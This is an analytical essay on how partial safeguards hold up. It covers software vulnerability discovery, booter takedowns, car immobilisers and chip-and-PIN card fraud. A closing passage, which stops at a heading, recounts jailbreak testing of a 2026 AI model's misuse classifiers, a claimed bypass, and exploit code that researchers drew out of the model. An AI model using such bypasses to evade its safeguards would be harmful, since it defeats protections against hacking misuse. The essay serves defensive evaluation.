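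The predictions are easier to reconcile over several years. In a discussion printed in *Blood in the Water* (2014), the honeymoon researchers describe a burst of discoveries after the first flaw, followed by a levelling-off. Discovery could therefore be slow while attackers are learning the program, fast once they know it, and slow again when few flaws remain. OpenBSD probably missed most of the slow first stage. Its developers had based it on an existing system in 1996 and repaired many flaws before version 2.3, so the code was not new to attackers by 1998.

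In the first months, a low count may mean that nobody knows the program well enough to attack it, while after several years of searching and repair it may mean that few flaws are left. The count alone does not show which is true, but the program's age and the amount of effort people have spent attacking it can.

Firefox provided a test of the familiarity explanation. In 2011 its developer, Mozilla, began releasing a new version every six weeks, each with an average of 290,000 new lines of code. Mozilla also maintained a slower edition for large organisations, and for a year this edition received little besides security fixes. If new code were the main danger, the fast edition should have had many more known flaws. In *Moving Targets*, Clark, Collis and colleagues (2014) counted 465 in the fast edition and 420 in the slow one over the same period. All but 45 of the 465 affected both editions,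 so they were in older, shared code. On average, 3 per cent of the flaws affecting a fast version were found in its new code while that version was current.

The researchers, three of whom had worked on the 2010 study, concluded that frequent changes had given Firefox a series of new honeymoons. That is possible, but the 97 per cent figure is weaker evidence for it than it seems. Only about a tenth of the code changed with each version, so most flaws would be in older code anyway. Six weeks is also much shorter than the 110-day median wait in the earlier study, and a flaw that somebody finds in the fourth week may not become public until the eighth. The comparison between editions is better evidence. It indicates that large amounts of new code did not make Firefox much more vulnerable in the short run, but it does not show that the new code was safe.

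All these records end in 2020 or earlier, so they cannot show how AI tools that search code have changed the delay. If familiarity is the main obstacle, a tool that can analyze an unfamiliar program in hours should shorten the honeymoon, and new code should lose more of its advantage than old code. But developers can use the same tools before release, so a quiet period after release could mean that they had already fixed the flaws attackers would have found first.

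### Safeguards carried over to a new AI model

AI developers reuse safeguards for the same reason that programmers reuse code. Suppose the company with the fraud filter replaces the model behind its chatbot but keeps the filter, which fraudsters have been studying for months. If they already know a wording that gets past the filter, that wording will still get past it on launch day. The new chatbot is then like a program released with a publicly known flaw, and the company may get no quiet period.

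Such flaws are common in software, making up about 21 per cent of the first flaws in the 2010 study and 34 per cent in closed-source products. A developer can avoid many of them by trying every known jailbreak on a new model before release. Refusal training is harder to predict than a separate filter because it changes the model itself. A jailbreak that worked on the old model may fail on the new one even if the weakness remains, and may work again after a small change.

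Reuse has advantages too. One reader of *Security Vulnerabilities of Legacy Code*, Schneier's (2013) blog post about the honeymoon study, objected that programmers who wrote their own encryption software instead of reusing well-checked code would introduce many new flaws. Similarly, a filter that the company has repaired for two years may be much better than a new one, even though fraudsters know it well. Replacing it every few weeks would force them to learn each new filter, but might also undo earlier repairs. If each replacement were trained on the same examples as the last, it might have the same weaknesses, much as both editions of Firefox shared most of their flaws.

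The 110-day figure does not apply to AI, because finding a flaw in an operating system can require expert knowledge, whereas anyone can reword a chatbot prompt and see the result in seconds. Users got around X's restrictions on Grok within about a day.

As with software, an AI safeguard's age should be counted from when attackers first encountered it, which may be long before the current model's release. If frauds stay at 30 a month for the first quarter after the launch, and fraudsters are still trying, that is more reassuring with a two-year-old filter than with a new one, because fraudsters have already had two years to learn how to beat the older filter.

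## Police takedowns of services that sell denial-of-service attacks

Websites known as booters sell denial-of-service attacks, so people with no technical skill can attack a target without studying it. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) gives typical prices of a few dollars to about $20 a month, for attacks that usually last five to ten minutes. These attacks are too weak to stop a major website but can cut off a home connection or an unprotected server. Customers, many of whom wrongly believe that using booters is legal, include gamers who knock opponents offline and teenagers who disrupt school exams.

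Police have seized the websites of booters (services that sell denial-of-service attacks), arrested their operators and warned their customers. Each measure is a partial safeguard because other booters stay open. The case is useful because researchers counted weekly attacks before and after each intervention. An incident here is any attack that a customer launches, even if it knocks nothing offline.

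### How researchers measure a takedown

Many booters use reflection. They send small requests to badly configured machines and falsely give the victim's address as the return address, so the machines send much larger replies to the victim. Researchers run decoy machines that look open to this abuse but record the target of each attack without passing it on.

*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) used five years of records from such a network, which has had a median of 65 decoys since 2014. The decoys recorded only a third of the probable reflection attacks in the logs of one large booter, Webstresser, but 97 per cent of those that used three common protocols. The paper also used the running totals of attacks that many booters display to impress customers. A few booters had clearly inflated their totals, but the combined figures fell at the same times as the decoys'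 counts.

A plain before-and-after comparison would be misleading, because attacks were growing by about 1 per cent a week and rose and fell with school holidays. Both studies therefore use an interrupted time series. They estimate the usual growth and seasonal pattern, work out how many attacks that pattern implies for the weeks after an intervention, and measure the gap. In simplified form:

log(expected attacks in week t) = a + b × t + seasonal effect + d × (1 in the weeks after the intervention, otherwise 0)

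Here a sets the starting level, b is the weekly growth and d is the effect of the intervention. Because the formula uses logarithms, the intervention multiplies the expected number of attacks by e to the power of d. For a set of seizures in December 2018, d was −0.393, which gives a multiplier of 0.675, so attacks were about 32 per cent below the expected level. Growth also matters when judging a recovery, because at 1 per cent a week, a count that has only regained its old level after ten weeks is still about a tenth below where it would have been without the intervention.

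The method has no control group, so it counts the effects of anything else that happened in the same weeks as effects of the intervention. Collier and colleagues also looked first for periods when attacks were significantly below the pattern, found five, and then matched them to events in the news. Their timeline has a dozen arrests, seizures, sentences and similar events in under three years, so even a random dip would probably have fallen close to one.

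Differences between countries make it less likely that the changes in attack numbers were a coincidence. After police seized Webstresser in April 2018, attacks fell in the United States and Germany but rose by 146 per cent in the Netherlands, whose police had led the operation. The researchers presume that the additional attacks in the Netherlands were reprisals.

### Seizures, sentences and advertisements, 2016 to 2018

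The last column of this table shows the size of each fall multiplied by its length. For example, a fall of 30 per cent for 13 weeks prevented as many attacks as normally occur in 3.9 weeks.

| Event | Fall below expected level | Duration | Weeks' worth of attacks prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter marketplace, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 |
| Court sentences a man over the booter vDOS, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks | 0.7 |
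| Police seize Webstresser and arrest its alleged administrators, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 |
| Court sentences an author of the Mirai attack software, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks | 3.2 |
| FBI seizes 15 booter domains and announces three arrests, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 |

Closing Webstresser, the biggest booter of its time, had little effect. The market began to shrink only after a fortnight and recovered within weeks. The December 2018 operation closed two of the three major booters at once, along with several small ones, and had a much longer effect.

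The longest effect came after HackForums, a large English-language hacking forum, removed the section where booters advertised and customers compared them, even though this closed no booters. Over the next 13 weeks, police also arrested 34 booter users in an international operation, so the section's removal may not explain the whole effect.

Sentencing had no consistent effect. The 40 per cent fall in October 2018 is the largest in the table, but it overlapped with other events that may have disrupted the market. In April 2017, a British court sentenced the operator of another booter, Titaniumstresser, to two years, but no significant fall followed.

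Advertising aimed at would-be customers did better. From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) bought Google advertisements warning people in the UK who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets had risen throughout 2017 but levelled off during the campaign, while attacks on American targets rose slightly faster than before. The United States serves as a rough control group, so this is better evidence of cause and effect than most of the falls in the table.

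The number of British attacks began to grow again in August, about two months after the advertisements stopped. Collier and colleagues call the reduction lasting, whereas Vu and colleagues write that the effect vanished soon after the campaign. Both could be right if growth resumed from a lower level than Britain would otherwise have reached, since some of the benefit would then have remained. The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds.

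### The takedowns of December 2022 and May 2023

On 14 December 2022, American, British and Dutch police began a much larger operation, seizing the websites of 48 booters, about half of those operating. The NCA also set up fake booters that showed a warning to anyone who registered. On 5 May 2023, police seized the websites of 11 booters, including nine booters whose sites they had already seized in December.

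Vu and colleagues measured the effects with four counts covering July 2021 to June 2023. Two came from decoy networks, Hopscotch, which the earlier study used, and AmpPot, which is similar. The third came from customer alerts supplied by Netscout, a company that sells protection against these attacks, and the fourth from the booters' own totals. The percentages below are calculated from the coefficients in the study's models. Percentages in brackets are not statistically distinguishable from zero.

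| Count | Weekly attacks before and after the first seizures | Effect of December 2022 seizures | Effect of May 2023 seizures | Christmas 2021, no seizures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch | 45,000 to 25,000 | −39% | (+27%) | −37% |
| AmpPot | 80,000 to 40,000 | −43% | (−33%) | (+24%) |
| Netscout, UDP attacks | 100,000 to 70,000 | −16% | (+3%) | −18% |
| Booters' own totals | 55 million to 45 million | −13% | (0%) | (−9%) |

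UDP is the type of internet traffic that reflection uses. The booters' totals are more than a hundred times Netscout's count of all attacks. Some of the difference is because Netscout leaves out minor attacks, but the booters' figures are still better evidence of how the number of attacks changed over time than of how many there were.

All four counts fell significantly after the first seizures and recovered within about six weeks. In Hopscotch, attacks then exceeded their earlier level. Vu and colleagues say the effect of the 2018 operation lasted about as long, but the 2019 study had estimated ten weeks. The later operation therefore seems to have had no longer an effect than the 2018 one, although it seized about three times as many domains in its first wave alone.

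Even the six-week fall may be partly seasonal. The Hopscotch and Netscout counts fell about as much around Christmas 2021, when nobody seized any booters, as they did a year later. The data cover only two Christmases, too few to establish what normally happens at that time of year. But the other two counts fell significantly only in 2022, and Netscout's UDP attacks reached their lowest level then, which suggests the takedown had a real effect. Vu and colleagues accept that their estimates may include a seasonal fall as well as the takedown's effect, and so be an upper bound.

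The second operation probably had little effect. The margins of error for Netscout and the booters' totals rule out a fall of much more than 10 per cent. AmpPot's margin is much wider, from a fall of 58 per cent to a rise of 9 per cent, so that count alone could not rule out a large effect.

### Sherman's two kinds of deterrence

Criminologists had seen similar patterns in street policing. In 1990 Lawrence Sherman reviewed 18 police crackdowns, meaning sudden increases in police presence, penalties or threats of arrest. Crime fell at first in 15 of them, but the effect soon began to fade in most of the longer ones.

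*Foot Patrol in Violent Crime Hot Spots* (Sorg, Haberman and colleagues, 2013) explains how Sherman divided the deterrent effect of police crackdowns into two parts. Initial deterrence occurs during the crackdown. It can fade while the police are still there, because offenders overestimate the risk of being caught at first and then learn that it is lower. Residual deterrence remains after the police leave and fades as offenders find out that they have gone. Sherman therefore recommended short crackdowns that move at random between places, so that the police would leave each place before initial deterrence wore off and residual deterrence would continue for a while.

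Policing experiments partly support this. Sorg and colleagues found that the effect of foot patrols in Philadelphia faded in areas patrolled for 22 weeks but not in areas patrolled for 12. They found no effect in either group after the patrols ended, compared with areas that had no patrols. Barnes, Williams and colleagues did find a residual effect in *Sweet Spots of Residual Deterrence*, which randomly assigned patrols to 15 places each day for 248 days. The best interval between patrols was four days.

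Booters are a harder test because a seizure can reduce attacks without deterring anybody, since customers may stop only because their usual website has gone. Of the 48 booters seized in December 2022, 23 never reopened, and those that did had 80 to 90 per cent fewer visitors than before. Attacks still recovered within six weeks, so enough people were launching them by other means. Any fear the seizures caused had either worn off or not reached those people. The recovery resembles Sherman's initial decay because the wider police campaign was still going on.

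The British advertisements fit his account less well. Their effect lasted all six months with no sign of fading, and perhaps two months more. This may be because the advertisements kept reaching people who were searching for a booter for the first time. An offender who sees the same patrol every night can learn how little it does, but these people had no such experience with the advertisements.

Collier and colleagues doubt that fear of arrest explains the pattern at all. They argue that booter customers depend on a shared belief that the attacks are harmless and practically legal, and that the advertisements undermined this belief. That belief has since weakened. Vu and colleagues found that by 2023, HackForums users rarely defended booters as legal and more of them expected arrests. This change in attitudes outlasted the fall in attacks, but it evidently deterred too few customers to prevent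 the rebound.

### What set the speed of the rebound

Operators could reopen a booter cheaply with a new domain name and a copy of their old site, and some kept spare names ready. Half of the booters seized in December 2022 came back, typically within 19 hours. If reopening the sites had been the only obstacle, attacks would have recovered in days, but they took weeks.

Customers returned more slowly than operators did. Most of the reopened sites had nearly the same name as before, yet few old visitors found them or were willing to return. A major directory of booters had shut down after the seizures, and operators announced their new addresses mainly on the messaging service Telegram. Only a quarter of the IP addresses recorded at one seized site later appeared at another, which suggests that many customers knew of just one booter. This could also explain why the closure of the HackForums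 marketplace mattered so much. Collier and colleagues cite research that found a similar reluctance to switch among customers of the booter vDOS. When PayPal closed its accounts, vDOS could switch to Bitcoin, but only 11 per cent of the customers who had paid through PayPal did so.

Market structure also affected the recovery, because police cannot hold down a market of many small sellers by keeping any one of them closed. In December 2018, the one major booter still operating took about 60 per cent of the recovering market, and smaller ones sometimes failed under the influx of new customers. Growth did not resume until March, when one of the closed booters returned under a similar name. In 2022, two major booters that accounted for over half of all self-reported attacks survived, but neither grew unusually fast. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters*, a summary by the Cambridge researchers,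 attributes that recovery to many smaller services.

Some customers may also have switched to a different kind of attack. After the 2018 operation, reflection attacks stayed flat while the booters' own attack totals grew again from March 2019. Collier and colleagues think that booters were moving to botnets, networks of hijacked devices that attack victims directly. Decoys cannot detect such attacks, so anyone relying on decoys alone would have overestimated how long the takedown worked. Botnets have since become very large. Akamai, an internet security company that helped American authorities disrupt two of them, estimates that the two controlled one to four million devices.

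It is less clear that repetition weakened the takedowns. All 11 booters seized in May 2023 reopened, compared with 25 of the 48 seized in December 2022, and the median time to get a site running on a newly registered domain fell from eight hours to two. Operators had evidently learned from the first seizure. But nine of the 11 had already come back once, so the police were now dealing with the most determined operators. The second operation was also less than a quarter of the size of the first, and it did not coincide with Christmas. Any of these differences could explain why it had less effect.

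Police have continued to combine seizures with warnings. News reports listed by Aviatrix, a network security company, describe a 2026 operation in which officials seized 53 domains and European police emailed 75,000 people asking them to stop. Weekly counts from that operation could show whether warning customers directly makes the effect of seizures last longer.

### Closing accounts on an AI service

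For the company with the fraud filter, the nearest equivalent to a seizure is an account ban. A ban may stop a fraudster for no longer than a booter's 19 hours offline if he can open a new account in minutes, but it may stop him for much longer if he must prove his identity or find a new supplier. The company could estimate this delay by measuring how soon banned users reappear, without waiting for fraud to rise.

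An AI company would also need a count of incidents from outside its own chatbot, because visits to the seized booters could not show what customers did elsewhere, and neither could traffic at MrDeepfakes. Banks' records of fraudulent messages from any source are closer to what the decoys measured, though they would not show which chatbot the fraudsters had used.

Police seize a website once and then leave the market alone for months or years, whereas a filter checks every request. The return of denial-of-service attacks within weeks of a takedown is therefore poor evidence of how quickly fraudsters would learn to beat a filter, but better evidence of how quickly they could replace a supplier that had shut them out.

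## Engine immobilisers and chip payment cards

Some partial safeguards have reduced crime for much longer than the booter takedowns did. Engine immobilisers were still protecting Dutch cars ten years after they became standard. Chip cards almost ended the use of copied British payment cards, but losses from fraudulent purchases made without the physical card nearly trebled in two decades. Both safeguards spread gradually, as drivers replaced old cars and banks and shops replaced old cards and terminals.

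### Immobilisers in the Netherlands

An electronic immobiliser blocks a car's electrical circuits unless the key is in the ignition, so a thief cannot hot-wire the car. In November 1995 the European Union adopted a rule requiring one in every new passenger car sold from October 1998, but not in cars already on the road. Manufacturers began complying before the deadline, and the share of new Dutch cars with an immobiliser rose from about 20 per cent in 1994 to 100 per cent in 1998.

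This made a good natural experiment, because a car's protection depended on when somebody built it and not on how attractive it was to thieves. Van Ours and Vollaard (2013), in *The Engine Immobilizer*, used Dutch theft and registration records for 24 car models from 1995 to 2008. Simply comparing old cars with new ones would have been misleading, since the risk of theft changes as a car ages and newer cars also have better locks. They therefore estimated the effect of the immobiliser, d, with a formula like this:

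log(theft rate) = d × (share of cars with an immobiliser) + adjustments for model, age, year of manufacture and calendar year

Immobilisers became standard in different models in different years, between 1995 and 1998, which let researchers separate their effect from that of other improvements. Central locking and alarms spread more gradually, so they are unlikely to explain a sudden drop in theft.

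The estimate of d was −0.72, which gives a multiplier of 0.49, so thieves were about half as likely to steal a car with an immobiliser as a similar car without one. But part of that gap arose because thieves turned to unprotected cars. Once protected versions of a model were on sale, thefts of the unprotected ones were about 30 per cent higher than they would otherwise have been, while thefts of protected cars were about 37 per cent lower. The 30 per cent estimate is uncertain, with a margin of error running from roughly no increase to about two thirds.

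*The engine immobiliser* (van Ours and Vollaard, 2016), the published version of the study, reports a net fall in car theft of 40 per cent after displacement. Carmakers had to fit 34 cars at 50 euros each to avert one theft, or 1,700 euros in total. The working paper cites an estimate that a vehicle theft costs society 6,600 euros, so the rule was worthwhile even if some thefts only moved to older cars.

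The effect on total theft must have depended on how many cars had immobilisers. If the working paper's two estimates had held throughout, total theft would have been only 4 per cent lower when half of all cars had the device, and 30 per cent lower when 90 per cent did. This calculation is rough because displacement probably changed as unprotected cars became scarcer, but it suggests that the fall was smaller than 40 per cent while many old cars were still in use. By 2010 almost 90 per cent of Dutch cars had immobilisers, compared with about a third of cars in the United States, which did not require them.

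### Which thieves gave up, and for how long

Immobilisers protected cheap cars best. In the working paper, thefts fell by about half among the two smallest classes of car, by a little over a quarter among medium-sized cars and by 15 per cent among executive cars, though this last estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Yet thieves had been stealing executive cars about four times as often as the smallest ones. Dutch police investigators thought that joyriders and people who wanted a ride home after a night out gave up most readily, while professionals who stole cars to sell had more reason to persist. Their account is anecdotal but consistent with the smaller fall in thefts of executive cars.

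The protection did not weaken during the study. Cars built up to ten years after the device became standard had roughly the same theft rates as the early protected ones. Thieves usually needed the key to take a protected car, and only a minority seem to have gone after keys. Van Ours and Vollaard had thought the protection might weaken because a device that is the same in every car gives all thieves one obstacle to concentrate on. Thieves took about ten years to find a technical way past it, and the method required preparation and expertise that a joyrider was unlikely to have.

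The study found little sign that car thieves moved to other crimes, but it checked only motorcycle theft. Motorcycle theft was falling from at least 1995, though it might have fallen faster without the immobiliser.

The Dutch figures stop in 2008, around the time professional thieves were learning to defeat immobilisers. Cars in England and Wales came under the same European rule. Recorded car theft there fell for about two decades from the early 1990s, then partly rebounded. Police link some of the rise to keyless theft, which targets cars that open and start without a key in the lock. The fall began before immobilisers were compulsory, so they cannot explain all of it. Keyless systems gave thieves a weakness to exploit that most cars of the 1990s did not have, so the rebound does not mean that the original device had stopped working.

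### British card fraud after chip and PIN

The chip in a payment card is harder to copy than a magnetic stripe, and the PIN makes a stolen card less useful in a shop. According to Pinsent Masons' *Chip and PIN hits credit card fraud says APACS*, the British chip and PIN scheme began operating on 1 January 2005 and became compulsory in equipped shops on 14 February 2006. It did not protect purchases by internet, phone or post, for which a buyer needed only the card's details.

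The banking industry has published its losses by type for more than 20 years. The table combines figures from its successive trade bodies, including APACS, as reported by Electronic Payments International, PYMNTS and UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026*. Amounts are in millions of pounds, not adjusted for inflation. Losses in shops overlap with other categories, such as fraud with stolen cards.

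| Year | In UK shops | Counterfeit cards | Remote purchases | All card fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 218.8 | 129.7 | 150.8 | 504.8 |
| 2006 | 72.1 | 98.6 | 212.7 | 427.0 |
| 2008 | 98.5 | 169.8 | 328.4 | 609.9 |
| 2010 | 67.4 | 47.6 | 226.9 | 365.4 |
| 2018 | 69.8 | 16.3 | 506.4 | 671.4 |
| 2025 | 86.3 | 4.7 | 423.5 | 594.9 |

Losses in shops fell by two thirds in two years and have stayed far below their old level. Total losses fell by 15 per cent between 2004 and 2006, but by 2008 they were 21 per cent higher than in 2004. The early decline was real, but it was a poor guide to total losses two years later.

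#### Copied cards abroad

Counterfeit fraud grew by 72 per cent between 2006 and 2008, even though British shops were now much better protected. APACS said that criminals were mostly copying the magnetic stripes of British cards and using the copies in countries without chip and PIN. This displacement did not last. Finextra's *UK card fraud plummets* reports that fraud abroad on British cards fell by 47 per cent in 2009. The UK Cards Association, which published those figures, said the overall drop in fraud that year had no single cause. But Light Blue Touchpaper's *UK bank fraud up by 11% in 2012* reports that the industry attributes the decline in counterfeit fraud to the spread of chip terminals abroad. Later figures support this explanation, as counterfeit losses were 96 per cent lower by 2025 than in 2004.

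British banks could not have achieved this alone. While foreign shops and cash machines still relied on the magnetic stripe, even a British card with a good chip was vulnerable.

#### Purchases without the card

The amount of remote fraud that chip and PIN caused is harder to estimate. In Pinsent Masons' *Chip and PIN sends card fraud online in the UK* (2005), APACS says the scheme's success forced fraudsters online. Losses from remote fraud rose 29 per cent, from £70.2 million in the first half of 2004 to £90.6 million in the first half of 2005.

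But remote fraud had been growing before the scheme began. According to ITPro's *Card-not-present fraud up 13 per cent*, it rose by 243 per cent between 2001 and 2008, which implies losses of about £96 million in 2001. It grew by about 16 per cent a year up to 2004 and by about 21 per cent a year over the next four years. At the earlier rate, it would have reached £276 million in 2008 instead of £328 million. If that rate would have continued and nothing else sped up the growth, displacement accounts for roughly £52 million of the £178 million increase at most. Britons spent more than six times as much online in 2008 as in 2001, so fraudsters would have had good reason to target online shopping anyway.

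Remote losses fell after 2008, when more online shops began asking customers for a password that their bank could check. The true fall may have been smaller. Light Blue Touchpaper points out that some banks changed their terms at the same time to make customers responsible for any purchase approved with the password. The industry counted only losses to banks and shops, so its figures left out any fraud that the bank refused to refund. Nobody knows how much money this involved, but financial firms received 483,666 complaints about disputed charges in the first half of 2012.

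#### What became of the total

Total fraud losses on UK cards fell to a low of £341 million in 2011. Finextra's *UK card fraud losses rise as crooks go back to basics* reports that they rose by 14 per cent in 2012 and attributes the increase to crude tricks for obtaining people's cards and PINs. Finextra's *Fraud losses on UK cards on the up* reports that losses rose again in 2013, to £450.4 million, and that remote purchases made up two thirds of that total. Total losses peaked in 2018. Losses from lost and stolen cards fell from £114.4 million in 2004 to £44.4 million in 2010, but were back up to £109.8 million by 2025.

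Despite the increase, fraud fell as a share of card spending. It was 14p of every £100 spent in 2004. Payments Industry Intelligence's *UK fraud increases* gives 12.4p for 2008 and 7.1p for 2012, and UK Finance gives 5.7p for 2025. Clayton (2020), in slides for a Cambridge conference, noted that remote card fraud had doubled since 2012 but the volume of payments had more than doubled, and concluded that the defenders were winning.

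That conclusion is reasonable for the amount of money stolen but less so for the number of victims. UK Finance counted 1.8 million cases of card fraud in 2016 and 3.8 million in 2025, although the total lost was slightly lower in 2025. The average loss per case more than halved, to £158. Criminals increasingly trick customers into revealing the one-time passcodes that now protect online payments, and they have to do it more often to steal the same amount. Whether card fraud has rebounded therefore depends on whether one measures total losses, losses per £100 spent or the number of victims.

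UK Finance also estimates how much fraud banks stopped, which gives an approximate block rate. Banks prevented £986 million of card fraud in 2016 and lost £618 million, so they stopped 61 per cent of attempted fraud. In 2025 they stopped 69 per cent. Losses stayed roughly level even though banks were stopping a larger share, because attempts grew by a fifth. However, these estimates come from the banks and cover every measure they use, not just chip and PIN.

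Contactless payment is more convenient in shops, but it has reopened some of the security gap. It usually needs no PIN, so a thief can use a stolen card for small purchases. Fraud losses in shops rose from £48.3 million in 2021 to £86.3 million in 2025, and more than half of the 2025 figure was contactless fraud. Even so, the 2025 losses were 61 per cent lower than in 2004, before adjusting for inflation.

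### Displacement and its opposite

*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) examined whether offenders who meet an obstacle go elsewhere, which is known as displacement. It reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which tries to make particular crimes harder or riskier to commit. The evaluations contained 574 observations of crime beyond the measures' own targets. Displacement appeared in 26 per cent of these observations, while in 27 per cent crime also fell among targets that the measures did not protect (diffusion of benefits). Where displacement occurred, it tended to be smaller than the gains, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which publishes guidance for American police.

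Unprotected targets can also benefit when offenders are unsure which ones are protected. The last Dutch cars built without a standard immobiliser had lower theft rates than older unprotected cars, perhaps because they looked like the protected ones. Van Ours and Vollaard are cautious about this because they had no theft rate for the same cars from before the change.

The percentages are shares of observations, so the 26 per cent figure does not mean that 26 per cent of prevented crimes happened somewhere else, or that displacement affected 26 per cent of projects. An evaluation that looked at ten neighbouring areas or types of crime could contribute ten observations, and a large shift would count the same as a small one. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* explains that two reviewers recorded whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion. A rise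 in crime in a neighbouring area can be consistent with displacement but have another cause, and *Appendix A* recommends the results only as a general guide.

The reviewers could also find only the displacement that the original researchers had looked for. Only about half of more than 200 evaluations had examined displacement or diffusion. A study that checks only the surrounding streets will miss a thief who takes up online fraud, and if blocked offenders scatter across many targets, the increase at each may be too small to notice. A later review of police operations, *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011), combined results statistically, but 3ie, which appraises such reviews, rates confidence in it as "Low".

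In Britain, the card fraudsters whom chip and PIN displaced went to other countries and to the internet, so a researcher who compared protected shops with others nearby would have missed both groups. Guerette and Bowers' results are good evidence against assuming that displacement always cancels a safeguard's benefits, but they are weaker evidence about offenders for whom distance hardly matters.

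### Why immobilisers left fewer ways round

Immobilisers left a car thief who lacked the key with few good substitutes. He could look for an older car, but thieves who wanted recent models to sell soon ran out of unprotected ones, and joyriders had fewer to choose from each year as owners scrapped old cars. It takes about 25 years to replace nearly all the cars on the road. Card fraudsters facing chip and PIN, by contrast, could use stolen details online from the start, and the number of online shops kept growing for unrelated reasons.

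The offenders also differed in commitment. Someone who tries to take a car on impulse may commit no other crime if it will not start. Copying cards in one country and using them in another takes planning and accomplices, and people who have gone to that trouble are more likely to look for another way to make money. Some professionals continued to steal cars and many card thieves are opportunists, but this difference in commitment helps explain why immobilisers reduced thefts of executive cars much less than thefts of small ones.

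Growing coverage can keep incidents falling for years after a safeguard begins to weaken. The fraud filter does not run in the company's phone app, and 40 of 100 attempts get through. Suppose the company extends the filter to the app, so that it checks every attempt, while fraudsters learn enough to reduce the block rate from 75 to 65 per cent. Incidents still fall, from 40 to 35, so the manager sees an improvement even though the filter now blocks a smaller share of the attempts it checks. Coverage cannot grow any further, so if the block rate then falls to 55 per cent, incidents rise to 45. The decline in incidents can therefore end once coverage is complete, even if fraudsters are learning no faster than before.

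To detect the weakening earlier, the manager would have to track the block rate on the website alone, where coverage has not changed. Van Ours and Vollaard similarly held coverage constant by comparing protected cars of different ages.

Extending the filter to the app would also close one route for displaced fraudsters, as chip terminals abroad did for people with copied cards. But the company cannot extend it to a rival's chatbot, whereas the European rule applied to every manufacturer's new cars.

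## The misuse classifiers on Claude Fable 5 in 2026

On 9 June 2026 the American AI developer Anthropic released one model in two forms. It gave Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted organisations, which use it to defend important software, and released Claude Fable 5 to the public with classifiers to stop people from using the model's exceptional hacking skills. Three days later, after hearing of a way past the classifiers, the US government issued an order that led Anthropic to withdraw both models. Fable 5 came back on 1 July with a new classifier.

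The government and Anthropic had to judge the safeguard after three days of public use, with no useful record of incidents. They relied on tests and a reported bypass, but disagreed about what these showed.

### What the classifiers block

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models, a report on their abilities and risks, lists classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, work on advanced AI, and attempts to copy the model by training another on its answers. When a classifier detects a restricted subject, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers in place of Fable 5. With the classifiers on, Fable 5 therefore does about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tests. A hacker whom the classifiers block can still get whatever help Opus 4.8 gives, so the classifiers withhold only the additional help that Fable 5 could provide.

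Many cybersecurity tasks are useful to both attackers and defenders. In July, after the dispute, Anthropic published a list that divides these tasks into four groups. An exploit is code that uses a flaw to break into a system.

| Group | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Making ransomware or spyware, sabotaging power or water supplies | Block all requests |
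| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, testing a network by breaking into it, finding flaws that other available models cannot find | Block requests until Anthropic can better limit access to trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, training staff | Allow requests |

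Anthropic calls the precautionary blocking a safety margin. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company made this margin much larger than in any earlier release, knowing that it would frustrate honest users. Early figures reported by SecurityWeek suggest that at least 95 per cent of sessions never triggered a switch to Opus 4.8, but most of the switches could still have been false alarms. If 500 of every 10,000 sessions triggered a classifier and only one of the 10,000 were an attempt at misuse, at least 499 of those 500 would be innocent.

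The cybersecurity classifiers cover fraud only when it involves hacking, so they would not have stopped the fraudsters who imitate banks. Anthropic has separate classifiers for some other subjects.

### Testing before the release

Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards in the month before the release. It also invited outsiders to look for jailbreaks. ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5* quotes the company as saying that more than 1,000 hours of this work produced no universal jailbreak, and that outside organisations then also found none. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), its own staff, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and private organisations spent thousands of hours in total on testing. According to the system card, breaking the cybersecurity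 safeguards was extremely difficult but not impossible.

The testers did find narrower jailbreaks. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the American security think tank CNAS, cites the system card as reporting that AISI needed only hours to develop a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5. Within days, AISI had extended it to long, multi-step tasks. CNAS does not say how many kinds of request the jailbreak covered. If it covered few, it is consistent with Anthropic's claim that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, but it makes the classifiers look weaker than that claim alone does.

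Earlier tests had also produced a reassuring result, but they could measure resistance only to methods the testers already knew or could invent at the time. CNAS reports that by January 2026, testers had made 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's defences over 1,700 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. In February, AISI announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

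### Withdrawal and return

Shortly after the release, a hacker known for jailbreaks claimed on X to have got past Fable 5's safeguards. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports Anthropic's reply that Fable 5 had not produced some of the answers the hacker showed, and that the others contained only general information that was already public. Anthropic added that persuading the model to answer after it has refused does not disable the classifiers, which are separate systems. It also said that a wider review of recent usage had found no case of anyone getting past the safeguards to obtain truly dangerous material. SecurityWeek cites no independent check of either account, so the hacker's claim remains unproven.

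The government acted on a different report. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to both models, inside or outside the United States. A US official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone. CNAS says the government had never before used export controls in this way to restrict an AI model.

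The government lifted the controls on 30 June. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reported the model's return the next day, while Mythos 5 remained limited to a group of American organisations.

### How serious the bypass was

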